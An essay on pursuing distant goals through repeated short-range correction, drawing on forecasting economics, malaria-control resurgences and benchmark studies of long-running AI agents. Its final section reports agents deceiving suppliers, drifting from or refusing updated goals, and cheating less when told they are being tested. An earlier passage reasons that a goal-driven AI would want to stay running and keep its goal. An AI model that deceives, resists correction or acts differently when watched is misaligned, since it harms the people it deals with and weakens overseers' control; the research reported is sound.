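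Every month the firm receives a new forecast of every future θ. The forecast for m months ahead equals the true value plus a random error with variance 1/τ(m), so τ(m) is its precision. The precision at each lead time never changes, but the firm knows it will get new forecasts for any given month as that month approaches.

Precisions add up. Suppose the firm's initial estimate for one month has a precision of 0.25, the forecasts it receives from ten to two months ahead add a total of 0.75, and the last forecast adds 4. The total precision is then 5, so the variance of the firm's final estimate is 1/5, or 0.2. The variance would be about 0.24 without the earlier forecasts and 1 without the last one.

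Millner and Heyen assume that the monthly targets are independent, so information about one doesn't help the firm predict the others. This is unrealistic for most prices, but it lets them calculate the value of accuracy at each lead time separately.

### How far ahead it pays to look

The firm's best policy is a weighted average of its previous output and its current estimates of all the targets to come:

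new x = a · previous x + b(0) · μ(0) + b(1) · μ(1) + b(2) · μ(2) + …

Here μ(k) is its estimate of the target k months from now, and the weights are

a = [1 + α(1 + β) − √((1 + α(1 + β))² − 4α²β)] / (2αβ)

b(k) = (a / α) · (aβ)^k

If changing output is free, a is zero and all the weight is on this month's target. The firm has no reason to prepare for next month, because it can move to any output then at no cost, so short forecasts work as well as long ones.

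With convex costs, the firm starts moving early to avoid a large jump later. If α is 1, it puts 39% of the weight on its previous output, 39% on this month's target, 14% on next month's and 5% on the one after. If α is 8, the weights on future targets fall more slowly, but they still halve about every two months. Millner and Heyen consider even an α of 3 fairly large, because a firm with that value would follow less than a tenth of the variation in its target even if it knew every target in advance.

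At an extreme α of 100, the weights halve about every five months. Raising β to almost 1, which makes the firm almost perfectly patient, lengthens this to only about seven months. How far ahead the firm should look therefore depends mainly on how long it needs to adjust cheaply, and very little on how much it cares about the distant future.

Millner and Heyen argue that if costs were not convex but rose only in proportion to the size of a change, short forecasts would again be perfect substitutes for long ones, because a rushed change would cost no more than a gradual one. That seems right for lasting changes but not for brief ones. For example, a firm that pays both to hire and to dismiss workers would want to know whether higher demand will last a month or ten years.

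### What each forecast is worth

The value function gives the firm's expected total payoff under its best policy. Forecast precision affects only this part of it:

−½ b(0) · Σ β^t · Σ (aβ)^(2k) / P(t, k)

The outer sum covers future decisions (t = 1, 2, 3, …), and the inner sum covers the targets that matter to each decision (k = 0, 1, 2, …). P(t, k) is how precisely the firm will know, when it makes decision t, the target k months after that decision. It equals the precision of today's belief about that target plus τ(k+1) + … + τ(k+t), the precisions of the forecasts that will arrive in the meantime. So the firm loses something from its remaining uncertainty at every decision, but it loses less from uncertainty about later targets.

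The formula simplifies if all the targets are equally uncertain at the start. Perfect forecasts for the next m months, and none beyond, then provide a share 1 − (aβ)^(2m) of the benefit of knowing the entire future. The results for β = 0.95 are as follows.

| Adjustment cost α | Loss avoided by knowing the entire future | Share of this from one month's foresight | From two months' | From four months' |
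|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 45% | 86% | 98% | over 99.9% |
| 3 | 27% | 70% | 91% | 99% |
| 8 | 17% | 53% | 78% | 95% |

High adjustment costs make long forecasts relatively more useful, but they also leave the firm less able to use any forecast.

Valuing each lead time on its own makes long forecasts look much better, because it ignores the later forecasts that would have corrected the firm's mistake anyway. Suppose the firm's initial uncertainty grows with lead time, so that the square of its precision falls by 10% a month. With α at 1, a tiny gain in accuracy ten months ahead is then worth 1.9 times as much by this method as the same gain one month ahead, because there is more uncertainty to remove and the warning improves every decision until the month arrives.

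Millner and Heyen imagine that the firm can divide a fixed total of precision among the lead times. When the total equals the precision of its initial belief about the current target, the firm puts most of it on forecasts one to four periods ahead. It puts very little beyond ten, even if α is 8 and the distant future is much more uncertain. It puts more on longer lead times if the total is only a fiftieth as large, a case Millner and Heyen consider unrealistic. Their result therefore depends on the firm having short forecasts good enough to act on.

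*Valuing predictability* (Millner and Heyen, 2017) also applies the model to hurricanes. A relief organisation on the American east coast might hear on Sunday that a storm will probably arrive on Friday, start moving supplies, and change its plans as each day's forecast comes in. The paper reports that errors in the predicted paths of Atlantic hurricanes fell most at the longest lead times between 1970 and 2015. Yet if α is 1 or less, much of the gain in value comes from the smaller improvements in short forecasts. Improvements at lead times beyond 48 hours contribute significantly only when α is above about 4, and even then those beyond 96 hours account for less than 15% of the gain. These estimates of the gain come from the model, and nobody has checked them against what relief organisations saved.

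### Choices that nobody can undo

The firm in the model can always reverse a decision if it pays enough. Its loss also depends only on how far it is from the target, so no single mistake can ruin it. Many real decisions lack one or both of these features.

Suppose someone owns an old forest and could clear it for farming. Over the next 30 years, farmland would produce a benefit of 10 and the forest a benefit of 6. Over the following 30 years, farmland would again produce 10, and the forest would produce either 0 or 24, with equal probability. The owner will find out which at the end of the first 30 years.

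| What the owner can do | Best plan without a long forecast | Expected benefit | With a perfect 30-year forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear now and restore the forest later for free | Clear, then restore if the forest proves valuable | 27 | 27 |
| Clear at any time but never restore | Keep the forest and decide later | 23 | 25 |
| Choose once, today, for all 60 years | Clear | 20 | 25 |

The long forecast is worth 0 when the owner can undo the clearing, 2 when the owner can't undo it but can wait, and 5 when this is the only chance to choose. In the last case, the owner is like the farmer in spring, but without a later spring in which to choose again. If chances to act come once a century, planners have to rely on forecasts that cover about a century.

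Waiting is worthwhile because the owner will learn something. An owner who kept the forest but learned nothing would expect only 18, so the information adds 5. Economists have studied this "quasi-option value" since the 1970s, and the OECD defines it as the value of the information that comes from delaying an irreversible commitment. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, points out that it is the value of learning for someone who has already chosen to preserve. The total advantage of preserving is smaller in this example, at 3.

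An agent that relies on repeated correction therefore has to keep its options open, which can be expensive. The forest's owner gives up 4 units of farm income during the first 30 years to be able to choose later.

Delays also limit what short forecasts can do. If a power station takes ten years to build, the builder has to forecast demand at least ten years ahead. By the time a one-year forecast can cover the station's opening, most of the money has been spent. An agent that reassesses its plans every decade can rely on ten-year forecasts only if its actions take effect within about a decade. If they take a century, it has to act on hundred-year forecasts however often it reassesses, and those forecasts deserved a weight of only one eleventh in the earlier example of noisy forecasts.

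Other goals are achieved only at the end of a long sequence of steps. Suppose a project has 100 stages, and each attempt at a stage succeeds 90% of the time. If one failure ends the project, its chance of success is about 1 in 38,000. Allowing one retry at each stage raises the chance to 37%, and allowing two raises it to 90%. To use these retries, planners don't need to predict at the start which stages will go wrong.

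An agent that relies on short forecasts still needs to know which step leads towards the goal. A driver crossing a continent can manage with an hour's traffic forecast but needs a map of the whole route. The map is long-range knowledge, but it covers roads, which change slowly. If nobody has a map, as in research on a technology that may turn out to be impossible, an agent can make a good decision at every step and still reach a dead end.

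Millner and Heyen add that their conclusions apply less to decision-makers large enough to change their own surroundings. The model suits a town adapting to climate change better than a global effort to limit climate change. It would also be a poor fit for an AI system that took over much of the world's farmland, because the system's actions would move prices and create opponents.

### A distant goal without distant forecasts

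Within these limits, a planner can pursue a goal much further in the future than it can predict. A government may want its pension system to be solvent in 2100 without knowing how many children people will have in 2070. It can change payroll taxes as birth rates and wages change, and it needs forecasts only long enough to make those changes gradually. Similarly, an AI system whose goal is to have as many trees as possible in the year 3000 can't predict which hillside will burn in 2700, but if it is still working then, it can replant after the fire.

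Rethink Priorities' *Uncertainty over time and Bayesian updating* describes the trade-off between larger but less certain long-run benefits and smaller but more certain near-term ones. A donor who gives once and never revisits the decision faces this trade-off in full. But if an agent can see and reverse its errors, its uncertainty about what it controls grows only until the next correction takes effect.

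Planning with short forecasts that are renewed answers one part of the washing-out argument. An agent that plans this way never has to act on forecasts of the distant future, so the fact that those forecasts are poor doesn't show that it can't steer towards a distant result.

Short forecasts, even when renewed, remain a problem for anyone who doesn't know what to aim for. A firm's target becomes clearer as each month approaches, and its profits show how badly it missed. Someone who wants the far future to go well gets no such feedback. If a health programme makes a country's population larger, no measurement in the next decade will show whether that is better or worse for people in the year 3000.

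Individual actions still wash out. In Millner and Heyen's policy, the previous choice has a weight of a, so the effect of any change the firm makes today shrinks to a times its size each month. After ten months, less than a ten-thousandth of it remains if α is 1, and about 4% if α is 8. The firm's later corrections erase the effects of its earlier choices, and do so faster when correction is cheap.

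An agent with a distant goal may therefore have less reason to act early than the reply from repeated correction suggests. If the tree-planting system expects to be able to plant cheaply in 2900, it can leave the farmland alone until then. For now, it would have reason to stay in operation, keep its goal, and prevent anyone from making the land permanently unusable. It can't determine from a ten-year forecast whether it will succeed in doing all three for a thousand years.

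## Malaria control and what happens when it stops

Governments and donors have run malaria programmes for about a century, and enough have stopped to give a good record of what follows when repeated correction ends. A programme works like a thermostat. Its sensor is surveillance, which uses blood tests, clinic reports and household surveys to find where people are falling ill. It responds with insecticide-treated bed nets, insecticide on the inside walls of houses, and drugs that cure patients before they infect more mosquitoes. Meanwhile, mosquitoes keep carrying the parasite from infected people to healthy ones, which pushes cases back up.

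### Why the cases come back

The basic reproduction number, R₀, is the average number of people that one infected person would infect, through mosquitoes, in a place with no control measures and no other cases. The disease can spread if R₀ is above 1, but each chain of infections dies out if it is below 1. *Malaria resurgence* (Cohen, Smith and colleagues, 2012) explains that control measures hold cases down, usually without changing R₀, which depends on the climate, the local mosquitoes and how people live. When control stops, malaria returns to the level that R₀ sets.

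A very simple model shows how fast this can happen. Let x be the share of people infected, and R the number that each would infect if everyone else were healthy. Only the healthy share, 1 − x, can catch the disease, so from one generation of infections to the next

next x = R · x · (1 − x)

This formula produced chaotic motion when the multiplier was 4, but with a multiplier of 2 it settles at 50%, which is the attractor state here. Suppose a programme cuts R from 2 to 0.5 and brings the share infected down to 1%. If the programme then stops, infections roughly double in each generation at first, and the share is back to 46% after seven generations. Reaching 0.01% before stopping would delay the return by only about seven more generations. The programme therefore has to continue in order to keep the district's infection level away from 50%.

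Real malaria is more complicated, because people acquire some immunity and mosquito numbers change with the seasons. But in a trial in Garki, northern Nigeria, spraying and preventive drugs reduced the share of people infected to below 5%, and the share soon returned to about 50% after they stopped. *Resurgent and delayed malaria* adds that illness and death need not resurge if people keep their improved access to diagnosis and treatment. Keeping that access, though, means continuing part of the programme.

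### Seventy-five resurgences

Cohen and colleagues searched the literature for places where malaria had risen for more than a year after a programme had reduced it. They found 75 such resurgences in 61 countries, from the 1930s to the 2000s. Earlier researchers had blamed 68 of them (91%) at least partly on the programme weakening, often for overlapping reasons.

| Reason for the weakening | Share of the 68 resurgences |
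|---|---|
| Shortage of money | more than half |
| Complacency or poor execution | 47% |
| War or disaster | 25% |
| Deliberate decision to stop | 25% |
| Residents' refusal to cooperate | 10% |

Researchers also blamed 59% of the 75 resurgences partly on conditions that helped malaria spread, such as migration or new irrigation, and 32% on resistance to drugs or insecticides.

Researchers gave a detailed analysis for only 45 of the 273 causes they suggested, although a weakened programme was still the suggested cause in 27 of those 45. The review covered only resurgences, so it can't show how often programmes lapse without one.

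Sri Lanka had one of the most dramatic resurgences. It recorded 2.8 million cases in 1946. A spraying campaign reduced this to 17 in 1963, 11 of them caught abroad. The government then followed the World Health Organization (WHO) eradication plan, which called for it to stop spraying and instead find and treat the remaining cases. But surveillance had weakened, and people were moving around the island to mine and farm. Cases rose from 150 in 1964 to 538,000 in 1969, or about fivefold a year. Malaria returned again in the 1980s, and WHO did not certify the island malaria-free until 2016.

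The thermostat in the heated room had the same chance of failing at every step, but a malaria programme may become more likely to fail as it succeeds, because people stop seeing a need for it. Cohen and colleagues call this the "out of sight, out of mind" paradox. In Thailand, the share of blood samples that contained parasites had fallen to 1.7% by 1969. Foreign aid for malaria control ended the next year, and within six years the share was 8%. Swaziland cut its malaria staff from 36 to seven once people no longer saw the disease as a problem, and epidemics followed.

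Money and attention can also disappear for reasons that have little to do with results. In the western Kenyan highlands, WHO paid for three rounds of spraying and then left the district to pay for the next, which would have taken its entire health budget. Zanzibar's president suspended spraying because he believed Africans were "malaria-proof". Joy Phumaphi, a former health minister of Botswana, recalls in Regroup Playbook's *The First Disease Back* that later ministers stopped giving malaria priority.

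### A lapse that ended within a year

*Impact of a one-year interruption to vector control on Bioko Island* (Galick, Hergott and colleagues, 2025) measured the effects of a lapse in malaria control while it was happening. House spraying on Bioko, part of Equatorial Guinea, began in 2004. It stopped in 2024 because funding negotiations ran late, though clinics went on treating patients and most people kept their nets. The island recorded 15,121 cases that year, 41% more than the average for the previous three years, and the share of people infected rose from 12.9% to 15.9%. The researchers estimate that normal control would have prevented about a quarter of the year's cases.

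Spraying resumed in late September, and by December monthly cases were close to what the researchers would have expected without any interruption. A new hospital had opened in January, which may have increased recorded cases, but its opening doesn't easily explain why cases fell after spraying resumed.

The effect of the thermostat in the heated room eventually disappeared because nobody repaired it. A malaria programme that sometimes lapses can still keep cases low most of the time if somebody reliably restarts it. A programme that runs for 20 years on average before lapsing, and then takes two years to restart, is running about 91% of the time. That figure holds only as long as a government or donor is willing to restart it.

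### The funding cuts of 2025 and 2026

Progress had stalled before the latest cuts. According to WHO's *New tools saved a million lives from malaria last year* (2025), a summary of its annual malaria report, there were 610,000 deaths in 2024 and 282 million cases, 9 million more than in 2023. The world spent $3.9 billion on malaria that year, against a target of $9.3 billion. Ethiopia had the largest increase in cases. *Understanding malaria resurgence in the Amhara Region, northwestern Ethiopia* collected explanations from experts, health workers and residents there, who mentioned conflict, COVID-19 and weak health services.

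WHO estimates that malaria control and other improvements prevented 14 million deaths between 2000 and 2024. Even if a resurgence reverses the fall in cases, the people who survived will still have lived those extra years.

In 2025, the United States closed its aid agency, USAID, and other rich countries also cut aid. Friends Europe's *Cuts to HIV and Malaria Funding in Mozambique, Nigeria and Uganda* (2026) puts the fall in health aid that year at 22%, or $11.2 billion. About 80% of USAID's malaria awards ended, according to CIDRAP News' *‘We are worried’: Malaria mounts a comeback after slashed US funding*. Spraying stopped in northern Zambia, where hospital admissions for malaria are now rising. At some clinics in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, the malaria death rate in January 2026 was three times as high as a year earlier. One doctor working in the region blames a shortage of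 drugs.

National figures are more mixed. allAfrica's *Southern Africa* (2026) links the cuts to rising cases in Mozambique, Nigeria and Uganda. Mozambique's cases rose by 18% in 2025, to 9.46 million, but RTP's *Mortalidade infantil recuou em Moçambique enquanto malária afetou 9,4 milhões em 2025* reports 13.23 million in 2023, before the cuts. Mozambique had 55% more cases in the first six weeks of 2026 than in the same weeks of 2025, but severe floods had also struck the region.

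Cases fell elsewhere. allAfrica's *Burkina Faso Records Dramatic Drop in Malaria Burden* (2026) reports 32% fewer cases and 44% fewer deaths in 2025 than in 2024. In Malawi, cases fell from about 2.4 million in the first half of 2025 to 1.8 million in the first half of 2026, according to allAfrica's *Malawi Records Sharp Drop in Malaria Cases* (2026). The head of Malawi's malaria programme attributes much of the drop to nets the programme handed out in 2024 and 2025. Nets usually last two or three years, so cases can stay low for a while after funding for the next round is lost.

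It is also unclear how much of the programme stopped. *African leaders and regional institutions*, a commentary on the cuts, reports that 40% of planned net campaigns were delayed and 30% of campaigns to give children preventive drugs were disrupted. But WHO's *World Malaria Report 2025* (2025), a briefing for its partners, says emergency work kept most of these campaigns on track.

Surveillance seems to have suffered more. WHO says countries cancelled or postponed most of their planned malaria surveys. According to the allAfrica article on World Malaria Day, better surveillance can make cases appear to rise, because health workers find patients they would have missed. By the same reasoning, worse surveillance can hide a real rise, so staff may take longer to notice that malaria is returning if a programme loses both its spraying and its surveys.

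Nobody can yet say how many people have died because of the cuts. KFF's *The Trump Administration's Foreign Aid Review* describes an internal USAID memo that projected 71,000 to 166,000 extra deaths a year if the President's Malaria Initiative, the main American programme, ended permanently. The programme has continued, with a 2026 budget of $795 million. But the Global Fund, which pools donors' money, has cut its grants to countries for 2026–2028 by an average of 18%.

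### Mosquitoes and parasites that adapt

Malaria changes in response to control, unlike a gust of wind, which isn't affected by someone pushing a golf ball back to its mark. Insecticide kills vulnerable mosquitoes, so the next generation descends mostly from resistant ones, and drugs select for resistant parasites in the same way.

Suppose one mosquito in 10,000 carries a resistance gene and that, where people spray, carriers leave 1.5 times as many offspring as other mosquitoes. The ratio of carriers to the rest then grows by half in each generation, and carriers become the majority after about 23 generations, which may take only a year or two. An insecticide that works better at first can select for resistance faster. If it gives carriers a threefold advantage, they become the majority after about nine generations.

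Mosquitoes and malaria parasites have already become resistant to several of the main tools. WHO reports resistance to pyrethroids, the standard insecticides on nets, in 48 of the 53 countries that checked for it between 2020 and 2024. Parasites became resistant to chloroquine and then to the drug that replaced it. Partial resistance to artemisinin, the basis of today's treatments, has appeared in at least four African countries, and WHO suspects it in four more.

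Malaria parasites have even adapted to the tests used to detect them. The most common rapid tests detect a parasite protein, and researchers in 42 countries have found parasites without a gene for it. A patient who carries these parasites may test negative, go untreated and continue to infect mosquitoes.

Because of resistance, a programme that does the same thing every year will gradually lose its effect, even with a steady budget. In terms of Ashby's law, resistance removes some of the regulator's responses, so the programme needs new ones just to keep up. Net manufacturers have responded quickly. The share of nets they shipped to sub-Saharan Africa that had a second ingredient to overcome resistance rose from 10% in 2019 to 84% in 2024. But the newer nets cost more, which makes the programme more vulnerable to budget cuts.

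Resistance has rarely been enough to defeat a well-run programme. Cambodia, Laos, Vietnam and their neighbours cut cases of the deadliest kind of malaria by 89% between 2015 and 2024, even though resistance to artemisinin first appeared in that region. Cohen and colleagues suggest that resistance may matter more for programmes that last, since it takes time to develop and many earlier programmes ran out of money before it did. Unlike rival agents, which could plan ahead, mosquitoes and parasites adapt only by selection.

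### Control, elimination and eradication

Control has kept malaria low only while money, attention and working tools lasted. Elimination, which means ending transmission within a country, reduces the need for all three. Even where R₀ is well above 1, malaria can't return to a country without the parasite until someone brings it in.

But travellers bring in new cases. If R₀ is 2, then in a standard model of chance outbreaks, the chain of infection from each imported case has an even chance of dying out by itself. The chance that all the chains from 11 imported cases, the number Sri Lanka had in 1963, would die out is about one in 2,000. If health workers find and treat patients fast enough to reduce R to 0.5, each imported case leads to only one further case in total, on average. The country can then stop most of its spraying, but it has to keep looking for cases.

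Of 50 programmes that eliminated malaria, Cohen and colleagues found later resurgences in only four: Armenia, Mauritius, South Korea and the former Soviet republics. This probably makes elimination look more durable than it is, because countries with good health systems and a low R₀ are more likely to achieve it. But Taiwan also avoided a resurgence, even though conditions there favoured transmission. Mauritius stopped regular testing after WHO certified it malaria-free, and malaria returned after a natural disaster. In South Korea it returned 14 years after elimination, probably with mosquitoes from North Korea.

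Measles control has the same weakness. Measles deaths fell to a record low in 2025, but 11 countries that had once eliminated the disease had large or disruptive outbreaks, according to Africanews' *Measles deaths hit historic low, WHO warns of vaccine gaps* (2026). The recent cuts have made malaria elimination less likely, because donors now prioritize protecting the people at greatest risk. That probably saves more lives per dollar this year, but it prolongs the need for full-scale control.

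Eradication means removing a disease from the whole world, so that no traveller can bring it back. WHO adopted this goal for malaria in the 1950s and gave it up in 1969, as resistance spread and practical problems mounted. One malaria parasite also lives in monkeys, which would make eradication harder.

Vaccination eradicated smallpox, which had no animal host. The last natural case was in Somalia in 1977, and countries then stopped routine vaccination without any resurgence. The remaining danger comes from people who have the virus or could make it. In 1978, a medical photographer in Birmingham, England, who worked above a laboratory that kept the virus, died of smallpox. One laboratory in the United States and one in Russia still hold official stocks.

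## How well today's AI agents hold a goal over long tasks

Many malaria programmes lapsed because people lost interest in a disease they rarely saw any more. An AI agent, an AI system that acts by itself to complete a task, can work at any hour and does not need to be kept motivated, so it might seem a more reliable controller than a health ministry. Since 2025, researchers have tested agents' reliability by giving them a goal and recording what they do over hundreds or thousands of steps.

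### The agent's loop

Most current agents are built around a language model, which takes in text and produces more text. An ordinary program turns the model into an agent by running a loop. The program sends the model instructions, a record of what has happened so far and a list of tools, such as email or a search engine. The model writes out its reasoning and selects a tool. The program runs the tool, adds the result to the record and sends everything back to the model for the next step.

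Eventually the record no longer fits into the model's context, the amount of text it can take in at once. The program then drops the oldest part or replaces it with a summary. To keep anything for longer, the agent has to write notes and reread them later.

Feeding a model's output back to it doesn't guarantee that it can steer toward a goal. A commenter on *Dangers of Closed-Loop AI*, an online essay by Worley, points out that a model can read its earlier output without ever learning how well that output served a goal. An agent that runs a shop can use its bank balance to correct its course, but a chatbot that continues a story has no such measure.

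A thermostat has one dial, but an agent keeps its goal in several places, and they can disagree.

| Where the goal is | How the agent can lose it |
|---|---|
| Instructions | Someone edits them, or later messages contradict them |
| Context | The program cuts it, or it fills up with examples of other behaviour |
| Notes | The agent overwrites them, never reads them, or saves a mistake as a rule |
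| Dispositions from training | The developer retrains or replaces the model |

### Why long tasks need feedback

Some AI safety researchers argue that any realistic long plan has to be closed-loop, because small errors compound. A ship that sails 3,000 km one degree off course misses its port by about 52 km. If the navigator checks the position and sets a new course every 300 km, the ship misses by only about 5 km, the error from the last leg.

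The same reasoning applies to an agent's mistakes. Suppose an agent makes a mistake on 1% of its steps, and any unrepaired mistake ruins the task. Its chance of completing 100 steps is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. If it immediately repairs 90% of its mistakes, only 0.1% of steps leave a lasting error, and the chance rises to 90%. Over 1,000 steps, the chances are 0.004% without repair and 37% with it. Repair therefore lets the agent complete a task ten times as long with the same chance of success, but success still becomes unlikely if the task is long enough.

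The agent does much better if a missed mistake does no immediate harm and the agent has another 90% chance of catching it at every later step. The chance that an error remains after any given check is then about 0.1%, however long the task lasts. This assumes that the agent never stops checking. If one mistake in a hundred makes it stop, the chance that it is still checking halves about every 6,900 steps. As with the thermostat that could break, those rare mistakes largely determine how long the agent lasts.

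The same researchers hope to use feedback to shape AI systems' values. Developers would test a model after each round of training and correct any drift, so they wouldn't need to get its values exactly right at the start. However, people are often unsure what they want a powerful AI system to do, so they may not know which way to correct it.

Worley is more worried about feedback, because a closed-loop system can measure its own results and change its behaviour without a person's approval. An open-loop system can't improve its own results, so a person has to step in to improve it, and that person can refuse. Worley would restrict AI systems that run without a person in the loop, especially those that improve themselves or train other AIs, and guesses that this might make people 20% safer. Worley accepts that the boundary is hard to draw, since a language model that nobody retrains can still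 change its behaviour through its notes and context.

I think the argument combines two different kinds of feedback loop, though. A thermostat responds to the temperature without ever rewriting its own rule, but most of the danger Worley describes comes from systems that rewrite theirs. Another commenter notes that factories have used neural networks for closed-loop control since the 1990s, with fixed limits on how far and how fast the networks can change a setting.

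### Agents that stop

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tested language models on running a simulated vending machine, with $500 to start and a daily fee of $2. The agent had to find suppliers, order goods by email, restock the machine and set prices. Each of these jobs is easy. Each model had five runs of up to 2,000 messages. The agent could see only the most recent 30,000 tokens (short pieces of text, often most of a word) of its record, but it could keep unlimited notes.

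Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, ending with cash and stock worth $2,218 on average, compared with $844 for the one person who tried the task. But in its worst run it sold nothing. On average, every model stopped selling before its runs ended, and Sonnet stopped after 102 simulated days.

Most of the collapses began with the same small error. The agent read the delivery date in an email and tried to restock the machine on the morning of that day, before the goods had arrived. It only needed to check again later in the day. Instead, one Sonnet agent declared the business closed, noticed that it was still being charged the daily fee, and wrote to the FBI to report a cybercrime. An o3-mini agent described its actions in words instead of calling its tools for about 1,300 messages. Both made the rare kind of mistake that ends correction altogether. A Gemini 2.0 Flash agent did recover after hundreds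 of useless messages, when it reread an old email and noticed the date.

A full context doesn't seem to explain the collapses. Sonnet kept making sales for an average of 51 days after its context filled up. Across the models, the correlation between the day the context filled and the day sales stopped was only 0.17. When Backlund and Petersson gave GPT-4o mini a longer context, it did worse. Better notes might have helped, but only if the agents had used them. Sonnet wrote a long summary every day and never read one back.

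Newer models are far less likely to stop. Andon Labs, Backlund and Petersson's company, now runs a harder version, *Vending-Bench 2*, which lasts a simulated year and takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. Suppliers may cheat or go bankrupt, deliveries may be late, and customers demand refunds. GPT-6 Astra leads the ranking with an average of $15,515. The best models keep using their tools at a steady rate all year.

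Agents can keep working at a job for a year without being especially good at it. Epoch AI's benchmark summary, *Vending-Bench 2*, gives Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000.

### Agents that correct towards the wrong thing

Holding on to a goal can also cause trouble if the goal leaves out something important, such as honesty. Andon Labs told its agents that it would judge them only on their bank balance. *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports average balances of $14,428 for GPT-6 Sol, $10,537 for Grok 4.7 and $9,235 for Claude Opus 5.5, and all three deceived suppliers as they kept correcting towards a higher balance. Opus once multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged those lower prices. Grok wrote in its notes that it should hide duplicate shipments,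 which turned a single act of dishonesty into a standing policy.

In other cases the goal itself shifts. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which agents managed a simulated share portfolio for 30 steps of three months each. Each agent was instructed to pursue one goal, either high profits or low carbon emissions, and shares that served one goal were bad for the other. Emails from unhappy investors and news about successful rivals then pushed the agent towards the opposite goal, but it was never instructed to switch.

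The researchers measured drift by comparing each run with one that had no such pressure. If an agent put 80% of its budget into the right shares when left alone and 60% under pressure, its drift score was 0.2. When the instructions only stated the goal, the four models' average scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.37 for a low-emissions goal and from 0.51 to 0.93 for a profit goal. A stronger instruction that the stated goal was the agent's only goal removed most of the drift. The pressure worked best when it appealed to the models' training to be helpful, for example with a claim that pension funds needed higher returns.

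Arike and colleagues also told agents to pursue profit temporarily and then return to cutting emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps of the temporary goal. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never put new money into the wrong shares in 240 runs, even after 64 steps, though it sometimes failed to sell all the wrong shares it already held. The other models also drifted more by keeping the wrong shares than by buying them.

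The researchers tested whether the agent drifted because the original instruction was by then too far back in the text. When they replaced the temporary phase with meaningless text of the same length, most of the drift disappeared, so distance was probably not the main cause. When they kept the incoming messages but replaced the agent's replies with nonsense, drift increased with the number of nonsense replies. This suggests that agents copy the pattern of their own past behaviour, although most of the correlations behind this were not statistically significant.

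Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the experiment with newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. All of them resisted the pressure for 30 steps. The researchers then had them continue for ten steps from the record of a GPT-4o mini agent that had already drifted. Several models kept drifting, even though the instructions still stated the original goal. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to that goal, and only GPT-5.1 did so in the longest test, which included a temporary goal. The others often invested new money correctly but kept the wrong shares they had inherited.

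Each model relied on a corrupted record to work out what it should be doing, like the machine that compared three copies of a bit after two had flipped. Restarting agents from a clean record, or having several copies vote, might prevent some of this.

In another test, Menon and colleagues changed the instructions after 15 steps, from profit to low emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. This persistence came from the record of past behaviour, which can preserve a mistake as well as a goal someone wants to last. It would also make the agent harder to correct.

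The results depend on the task. When the agents ranked patients in a simulated emergency room instead of trading shares, most recovered from inherited drift. The models in the study date from 2025 or earlier, so today's best models may be more resistant to drift.

### Agents that repair a mistake and then repeat it

An agent can keep its goal and fix its errors without learning from them. *AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) put agents in charge of 20 vending machines for 180 simulated days. The machines shared one warehouse, deliveries took about three days, and visiting a machine cost 35 yuan. The paper compared the agents with a simple program that estimated demand from the previous 30 days and restocked the machines weekly.

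That program, which followed a fixed rule, turned 40,000 yuan into 211,000. GPT-6.1 Sol beat it with an average of 309,000, but the other four models fell short, averaging between 92,000 and 148,000. All 15 model runs made money, so none of the agents collapsed as the early vending agents had.

One GLM-5.3-Flash agent repeated a mistake it had corrected five days earlier. On day 163 it placed four requests for four units each of a product when only three units were left in the warehouse. The system rejected the requests, and the agent sensibly sent the three units to one machine. On day 168 it placed the same four impossible requests and corrected them the same way. A Kimi K3 agent ordered an identical bundle of 21 products six times, though some of the products weren't selling. Shi and colleagues chose these cases as illustrations and don't say how common such failures are. But in 13 of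 the 15 runs, assets grew more slowly near the end than near the beginning. Changes in the weather and in stock levels may explain part of this.

The GLM agent could have used its notebook to build up a lasting correction, as the body does by growing more beta cells, but it didn't turn its repair into a rule.

Other agents do excellent work and then stop. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* describes an experiment in which Claude Fable 5.2 coordinated more than 1,000 other agents for eight days and produced a working operating system. The agents corrected one another by testing and reviewing code, but they had no reason to continue once the task was over. Unless somebody maintains the system, it will gradually stop working with new hardware, so over a century those eight days of correction would look much like a one-time intervention.

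### From simulated months to decades

A run of the original Vending-Bench took only five to ten hours of real time. Such tests show whether an agent can get through thousands of steps, so they are useful evidence about errors that accumulate with each step. They are much weaker evidence about failures that come with the passage of years, because nobody retires the model, sells the company that runs it or changes the law during a simulated year.

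The number of runs is also small. If an agent gets through five simulated years without a breakdown, its chance of failure could still be as high as 45% per year, at the usual 95% confidence level. Showing that the chance is below 1% per year would take about 300 simulated years without a breakdown. Andon Labs puts the cost of a year with GPT-6 Astra at $810, so this test would cost about $240,000, which is affordable. But even an agent with a 1% annual failure rate would have only a 37% chance of lasting a century. The test would also cover only the kinds of failure that the simulation includes.

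Agents may also behave differently because they recognise a test. Fable 5.2 came only 12th on Vending-Bench 2, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news item. It treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a trap and customers' complaints as exam questions, and its orders were too small to get wholesale prices. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 and its sister model Mythos 5.2 more often voiced a suspicion of being tested than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic, their developer, says this makes their real-world behaviour harder to predict.

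A model's suspicion that it is being tested can affect what it does. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave models a task that tempted them to cheat. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when an extra sentence told it that the task was part of a benchmark. The same sentence barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of attempts without it and 53% with it. This was a quick experiment on one task. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, notes that Anthropic found signs of test awareness shaping a choice in 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, but that Anthropic said little about how the behaviour changed. An agent that holds its goal well in a test might therefore hold it better or worse when it thinks nobody is checking.

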